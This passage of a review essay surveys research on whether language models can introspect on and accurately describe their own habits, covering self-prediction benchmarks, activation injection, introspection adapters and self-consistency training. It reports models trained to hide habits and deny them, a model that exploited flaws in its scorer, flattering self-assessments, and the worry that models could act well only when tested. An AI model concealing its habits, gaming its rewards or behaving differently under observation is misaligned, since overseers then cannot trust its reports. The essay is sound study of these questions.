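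They also repeated the temperature experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always said their temperature was "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their judgments of their own temperature were no better than chance, and no better than other models' judgments of it from the same sentences. The wording of the request apparently influenced the answers far more than the temperature did, so the example is doubtful even by Comșa and Shanahan's standard.

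The definitions differ on whether a gambling model is introspecting when it writes out twenty imaginary gambles, chooses an option in each and reports that it usually takes the risk. Its report is accurate and depends causally on its policy, so Comșa and Shanahan would call it introspective. Song and colleagues would not, because a researcher could give the model the same twenty gambles and count its choices with no more computation.

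Neither definition settles whether the model has an explicit self-model. Before it counted its choices, it may have had no representation of its strategy. A model could also have an explicit self-model without privileged access. Like the woman whose friends tell her that she interrupts people, it could learn about its habits from test results that its developers had published, then use that knowledge in reasoning and planning. Privileged access matters instead because it would let researchers learn things from a model's self-reports that they could not learn as easily by testing it.

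### A theory of AI assistants

If models lack privileged access to their own habits, they could still describe them by drawing on a general theory of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by asking models about "capable AI agents in general" as well as about themselves. The models were poor at predicting how often they would behave in certain ways in different situations. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, sycophancy, subject knowledge, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents.

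The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates. In the last column, the prediction of the tested model's behaviour comes from the average of the other models' self-descriptions.

| Information in the prompt | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
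| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The 0.35 is harder to interpret, because averaging several answers tends to cancel out their errors. Comparing individual answers avoids this problem. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated only slightly more with their own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

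One possible explanation is that the models all behave alike, leaving little for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation between situations was specific to each model. It was only about 4% for knowledge of various subjects, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models, but about 97% for tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. Self-knowledge could have added a lot on those tests, but the models saw only the start of each agent task, so they also had to forecast how a long interaction would go.

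Giving models a record of their own behaviour in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19. An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. Like the observers in the job-applicant experiment, the analyst did at least as well as those it was judging.

The models' answers about themselves contained a little information that the average behaviour of other models did not. After the researchers accounted for that average, answers based on the exact questions still correlated with behaviour at 0.12, mainly because of the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the models may have responded to something in the questions that the average did not capture.

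The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale where 1 means behaving that way every time. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. On knowledge of various subjects, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher scores. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than their planned comparisons.

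Three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, though the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Letting the models reason before answering helped two of the three predict their own behaviour from the exact questions, but their predictions about AI agents in general also improved.

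Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might predict a single reply but not a general tendency. A model has to compute the start of its reply to write it, so fine-tuning can connect that computation to an answer about the reply. But no single run computes how often the model gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations. That rate is a good example of an implicit policy because it exists only as a consequence of the policy in the model's weights. This would explain why Binder's models could predict the second character of a reply but had no special advantage in predicting their own sycophancy.

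The gambling model may be an exception. In Wang's experiments, a single vector produced both the model's choices and its self-descriptions, and that vector was present in every run, including when the model answered questions about itself. Most habits that models learn in ordinary training may have no such vector.

### Could the text give the answer away?

A model can also describe itself correctly by using clues in the prompt. Singh and colleagues argue that many tests of introspection don't rule this out. Besides the experiment on ethical violations, they re-examined one in which models were given a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models then chose one of three levels to predict how strongly their own activations favoured the true answer, Paris.

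Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction from the names "France" and "Rome" alone, before the network had processed them further. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model itself 48%. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 50% and 46%. The names alone may be enough to predict the answer because models have learned more about some places than others. The models could therefore have made their predictions without consulting their activations.

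The strongest reply to this criticism comes from experiments that change a model's activations without changing the text. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations at one of them, and asked it which one. The text contained no clue, but the model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this result either.

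But the task may be easier than it looks. A simple probe identified the altered sentence with 99.1% accuracy. Early in training, the probe was already 98.3% accurate while the model was still answering at chance. Even when the network's weights were still random, the probe reached 37.2%. An injection apparently leaves an obvious trace that the network's architecture carries forward, so a model could learn to report the trace without being able to inspect anything else about itself. The injections were also four times as large as typical activations. When Rubin and colleagues made them at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

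Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) sets out a stricter test. The test alters part of a model's computation during an ordinary task and asks the model what changed. It also includes sham runs in which nothing has changed. A report counts only if it contains information about the change that the prompt, the visible output and general disruption can't explain.

Plunkett's experiment with random preferences answers much of the criticism for learned strategies, because the model could not have inferred those preferences from the prompt or from a general theory of AI assistants. Singh and colleagues credit the study with strong controls against such clues, but they still doubt that the model observes its preferences as it answers, since it may have stored knowledge about them during training.

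That doubt matters more for claims that models monitor their own processing than for claims about an explicit self-model, which can be a stored representation. A larger problem for claims about a self-model is that the model was playing characters such as Macbeth, so the results don't show whom the representation is about.

### Asking about someone else

The experiments with risk vectors have a similar gap. They compared the model's choices with its descriptions of itself, but not with its descriptions of others. If a vector strengthens a general concept of risk, it might make the gambling model describe everyone as a risk-taker. A *self-versus-other control* would change the model's strategy, as these experiments did, and also vary whom the question is about, as Blandfort and Pawar did without changing the strategy.

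Researchers would first ask the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it, another AI model and a person are to take risks. They would then add a vector obtained only from the model's choices and ask the same questions again in separate conversations. This invented example shows how the ratings might change under three explanations.

| What the vector affects | Change in rating of itself | Change in rating of another model | Change in rating of a person |
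|---|---|---|---|
| A general concept of risk | +35 | +33 | +34 |
| The model's idea of AI assistants | +35 | +33 | +2 |
| A representation of the model itself | +35 | +3 | +2 |

If *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the model's ratings of itself before and after the intervention, and *O*₀ and *O*₁ are its ratings of the other subject, the self-specific change is (*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*O*₁ − *O*₀). When the other subject is another model, this change is 2 points in the first two rows and 32 in the third. The subtraction also removes any flattering bias that lowers the model's self-rating by the same amount before and after.

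The starting ratings should be similar and near the middle of the scale. If the model already rates a person at 95, that rating can rise by only 5 points, which would make the vector look more specific to the model than it is. The researchers should also ask which option each subject would choose in gambles that do not mention risk, because a vector that merely favours the word "risk" could otherwise affect the answers.

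Ratings of others might also rise because a model that has learned that it takes risks reasonably infers that similar models do too, much as people often assume that others share their habits. To limit this kind of inference, the researchers could run a second version whose prompt gives all three subjects the same record, such as turning down six of their last ten gambles. If the vector still raised all three ratings equally, it would probably be affecting how the model judges risk-taking in anyone.

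Song's work on near twins suggests including the original model from before fine-tuning as a comparison, because a very different model would be too easy to tell apart. If the self-model is specific to the fine-tuned version, the rating of the original should stay the same, as long as the prompt makes clear which version to rate.

Finally, the word "you" could cause a difference by itself. To test this, the researchers could refer to the model by name in some questions, and in others ask it to play a cautious accountant and answer as "I". If the vector made the accountant call himself a gambler but didn't change how the model described him in the third person, it would be changing how the model speaks for whichever character it is playing. If the vector instead represented the model itself, it should affect answers about the model whether the question says "you" or uses its name, and the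 accountant should stay cautious.

Researchers could also test the general theory by changing it. They could fine-tune a cautious model on documents that describe other AI assistants as reckless. If the model still made cautious choices but now described itself as reckless, its self-description would be coming from the documents and not from its own strategy.

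## Does training a model to describe itself reveal a self-model or create one?

Suppose researchers train the gambling model to answer "I take risks" when someone asks about its attitude to risk. The answer is true, but training could have produced it in three ways. It might have connected the model's answers to a representation that already guided its choices. It might have created a new representation of the strategy. Or it might only have taught the model to give that answer to that question.

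The difference would show if researchers later trained the model to choose cautiously, with no further training on descriptions.

| What training on descriptions did | Self-description once the model has become cautious | Description of a strategy the training didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Opened access to a representation its choices use | Changes to "I avoid risks" | Often correct |
| Built a new representation | Changes only if the new representation follows the choices | Correct only if the model can form such representations for other strategies |
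| Taught a list of answers | Stays "I take risks" | No better than before |

Training a model to describe itself might create a new representation of its strategy. That representation could go out of date when the strategy changes, or training could connect it to the model's choices closely enough that it changes with them. Descriptions that follow later changes in the strategy are therefore evidence that the model didn't just memorize a list of answers, but they don't show that it represented its strategy before the training.

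### Learning to explain one's own answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about how they work. In one task, Qwen3 8B received multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A" and had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. It got 8.9% of these predictions completely right before training and 83.4% after training on correct explanations of its own behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen's behaviour, reached 58.1%.

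In a second task, models described what kinds of text activate a given feature. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, ahead of Qwen3 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Li and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues object that a model's activations are already in the format it processes, while any other model first has to learn to translate them.

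The scores of closely related models support the objection. Llama 3 8B and a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B described the target's features about as well as the target did, scoring 77.0 and 77.1. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its chat version described the features better than the target did, by 57% to 43%. As in Song's comparison of very similar models, an advantage that a model shares with related models is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

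In a third task, models predicted how copying activations from one prompt into another would change an answer. Qwen got 64.0% of these predictions exactly right when it had access to the copied activations and 59.9% when trained without them, so most of its success evidently came from the text of the question.

It is also hard to call these explanations the model's own, because fine-tuning changes the model and the correct explanations all came from the model before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. If the training also shifted how the model answered, then learning those explanations better would make it describe its current self less accurately.

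### Explanations that kept up with behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) turned this difficulty into a test. They again trained Qwen3 8B on explanations of the original model's behaviour, but added a penalty for answering differently from the original. The training minimised

−log *p*(explanation) + *λ* × drift,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the supplied explanation, drift measures how far its answer probabilities have moved from the original's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

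The penalty reduced the drift without eliminating it. On about 80% of new questions, the trained model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original's. The remaining questions can help distinguish accurate self-description from imitation of the supplied explanations. For example, the original might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answered B both times. If the trained model had only learned to imitate the explanations, it would say that removing the hint would change its answer to B, whereas a correct description of its current behaviour would say that the answer would stay the same.

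The researchers ran the test on hints and two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and explained how its verdict depended on an instruction that framed the story. In the other, it explained how a description of the user's job affected whether it refused a request. When its original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral verdicts and 63% for refusals.

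Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. The trained model's behaviour also drifted much further from the original's. During training on the hint task, agreement between the two models' answers fell to about 54%, compared with about 86% with the penalty.

The trained model's behaviour might simply have become easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of that behaviour. The copy explained it correctly 78.5% of the time, as often as the first trained model had correctly explained the original model's behaviour. The first trained model explained its own behaviour correctly about 88% of the time, so it had an advantage that the fresh copy lacked.

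An even clearer result came from behaviour the explanation training had never covered. The researchers invented nonsense questions, such as which label an imaginary classification gives to a "sorvian crystal". They trained the model to answer these while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary questions. The model then correctly explained how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A model with the same explanation training but no training on the nonsense questions performed at chance.

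The model was still right 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. It nearly always followed the hint on these, so "my answer would change" was a good guess. But it also had to name the answer it would give without the hint, and those answers were spread almost evenly over the four options, so it could not have taken them from a list of learned explanations.

### What did the training connect?

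Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answers and explanations depended on the same internal states. They paired questions that had the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations between the two, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far this moved the answer and the explanation towards those for the other question. Across all the positions they tried, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and about 0.20 in the original model.

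This fits Atkinson's finding that adapters with faithful reports share more components between choosing and reporting. But here the request for an explanation contained the whole multiple-choice question, including the hint, so answering and explaining both started by processing the same text. The shared text can't fully explain the high correlation, because the original model processed it too and its correlation was low. But it does allow the model to explain itself without representing the general habit "I follow hints". The model could instead use the kind of self-simulation that Binder's group proposed, working out its answer with and without the hint. To test for knowledge of the habit, researchers would have to ask about it with no multiple-choice question in the prompt.

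A further patching experiment gave mixed results. An explanation has to name the answer the model would give without the hint, so anything that changes that answer should also change the explanation. This held when the researchers copied activations from questions where the hint mattered into questions where it didn't, but not in the other direction. They don't know why the two directions differed, though this version of the test was noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the patched text.

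It is also unclear why the penalty matters. Guo and colleagues propose that explanations come to follow current behaviour when the training explanations agree with that behaviour often enough. To test this, they wrote new explanations at every step of training and controlled the share that were correct for the model at that moment. The effect appeared when at least 70% were correct and disappeared at 60% or below. The model's distance from the original hardly varied, so the effect seemed to depend on agreement with current behaviour rather than on that distance.

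Their experiments with the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, suggest that the proposal is wrong. At higher rates, the model drifted further from the behaviour that its training explanations described. Under the proposal, its explanations should then have stopped matching its current behaviour. Instead, they matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour by a wider margin. The effect also persisted when all the training explanations described Llama's behaviour, although these agreed with explanations of Qwen's behaviour in only 53% of cases. That is hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold, unless the threshold depends on the learning rate, which was higher in the experiment that found the threshold.

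The effect may also depend on the rank of the LoRA adapter. On the hint task, it was absent at rank 80 and below, first appeared at rank 96, and grew up to rank 256. Behaviour drifted at every rank, so even models with small adapters had something new to describe. In Wang's and Bozoukov's experiments, the adapters that made models risk-seeking mostly had ranks of 64 or below. If researchers trained the gambling model's self-descriptions with an adapter that small, they could not assume that the descriptions would follow later changes in its choices.

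In these experiments, training seems to have connected the model's explanations to an ability it already had. Before this training, the model could answer the questions, but it explained its answers correctly only 14 to 18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. After training, its explanations drew on much of the same processing as its answers. This shared processing amounts to more than a list of answers, but not yet to a representation of a strategy.

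### Adapters that bring out hidden habits

The strongest argument that training reveals something already present comes from adapters that make models report habits they otherwise deny. In *Introspection Adapters*, researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, made that copy describe its own habit. They also attached the adapter to models with habits that were not in its training data.

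Researchers tested the adapter on 56 models whose developers had given each one a hidden habit and trained it not to admit the habit. With the adapter attached, 50 of the models described their habit correctly at least once. An automated investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

The researchers argue that the adapter elicits an ability the models already have. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in one layer performed 68.9% as well as a full adapter. Even a single fixed vector made correct reports 2.38 times as common. Because every model received the same vector, the differences between their correct reports must have come from the models themselves, except where a model guessed a common kind of habit by luck.

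They also looked inside a model trained to add warnings about protective gear to its answers. Without the adapter, words related to this habit were active in the middle layers while the model described itself, but faded before the final layers. With the adapter, they stayed active through to the output. However, a model that adds such warnings to everything might activate these words for any question. The adapter might then be turning the beginnings of a warning into a description of the habit, without the model having represented the habit as its own. Researchers could check whether the words are just as active when someone asks the model for a recipe instead of a description of itself.

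Other results suggest that the adapter has limited access to what a model represents. When the model used to train the adapter already had a habit, it reported that habit only 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 22 to 26% when the researchers added the habit later. The adapter may therefore be better at detecting recent changes than habits themselves. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers reported 16 of its 52 habits, but it never mentioned the aim behind them, which was to get high scores. This may be because the adapter's training included only one target habit per model, but the aim was the closest thing this model had to an overall strategy.

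False reports are also common. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on seven hidden habits. Models reported some habits every time, others sometimes and others never. Where the adapter failed completely, the models falsely reported other habits more than 95% of the time.

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. The method detected all seven habits, although the questions never mention them. An otherwise similar adapter trained towards a random direction produced no correct reports.

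This is good evidence that a model can describe the state behind a habit while that state is active. It is much weaker evidence that the unmodified model has an explicit self-model, because the adapter's training activates the state when the model describes itself. The training thus supplies the link between a habit and its description that a self-model would have to provide. Kutsyk and Zieliński designed it this way because they saw no reason to expect the state to influence an ordinary self-report.

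To learn what the gambling model represented beforehand, researchers would have to test it without the adapter. They could ask it about the bank that bars risk-takers and the bank that bars cautious advisers. If it answered both questions correctly, and both answers depended on the same state it later described with the adapter attached, then the adapter revealed a representation the model already used. If it could answer them only with the adapter attached, the model probably uses that representation only because of the adapter.

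### Training that changes its own subject

Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before this training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviour.

The first problem resembles what happened in Guo's experiments without the penalty, and holding behaviour steady might reduce it but would not solve the second problem. Guo's group trained a separate model for each task and tested it mainly on questions of the same kind. Plunkett's training gains carried over to new preferences, but only within one kind of choice. Blandfort and Pawar also asked for a rate of behaviour over many conversations, which is harder.

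Some recent training has transferred further. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models learned to predict how various edits to a prompt would change their answers, and then did much better on hint questions, which the training had not included. The researchers knew of no earlier training of this kind that had transferred to an entirely new setting, but they do not conclude that the models introspect. Transfer alone would not show that the models had learned about themselves, because they might have learned how language models in general respond to hints. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which improved three models' predictions of their own behaviour, therefore includes a check that uses a different model's behaviour as the correct answers.

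### Should developers train for self-consistency?

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should explicitly train models so that their self-descriptions agree with their behaviour. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so a model can earn a good score for saying that it refuses to write stereotypes and another for helpfully writing some, without being penalised for the contradiction. The paper proposes scoring the two responses together, so that training can change either the description or the behaviour to make them agree.

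Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried both. To train descriptions, they had a model learn to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each biased towards heads or tails to a different degree. It learned the stated bias of 50 coins but saw only flips of the others. For 40 of those others, the researchers then rewarded the model for stating a bias that predicted the flips it generated itself. If the model generated *h* heads and *t* tails, a stated probability of heads *p* earned

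*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*).

For seven heads and three tails, this is highest at *p* = 0.7, so the reward favours an accurate report without anyone supplying the true bias.

The model's reports also improved for the last ten coins, which were not used in this stage. The fit between stated bias and actual flips, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model given the correct biases for the other 90 coins reached 0.62. The training evidently taught the model a fairly general way to turn a learned tendency into a number, rather than a list of biases.

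The researchers also asked a model to state its rules for handling various kinds of request. After they trained it to state rules that fit its replies, another model could use those rules to predict its refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Training the model to follow its stated rules instead reduced its failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Changing a model's replies to match its self-description makes the description true, but the description still isn't based on how the model behaves. Similarly, a man who calls himself punctual and then starts arriving on time has made his claim accurate, but he didn't base it on his habits. A model trained in this way may be safer, but if later training made it reckless, there would be little reason to expect its stated rules to change. Training for consistency can also reward useless behaviour, since a model that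 refused every request and said so would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining this training with rewards for being helpful, or with a limit on how far the model may drift.

Pres and colleagues also consider whether consistency training would create a self-model. A network with only a few habits could store a separate description of each. As the training covered more situations, it would become more efficient to use one representation of "what I tend to do" for both descriptions and behaviour. Some researchers worry that a model with such a representation could more easily recognise that it was being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee and might report an intention to deceive. But they concede that consistency does not guarantee honesty, and a model's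 reports most need checking when it has something to hide.

The experiments with coins and refusals measured only how well descriptions and behaviour agreed, so they do not show whether a single self-representation forms. Separate links between description and behaviour, one for coins and one for refusals, could have produced the same agreement. A first step towards finding out would be to train one model on both, change how it refuses, and check which of its self-descriptions also change.
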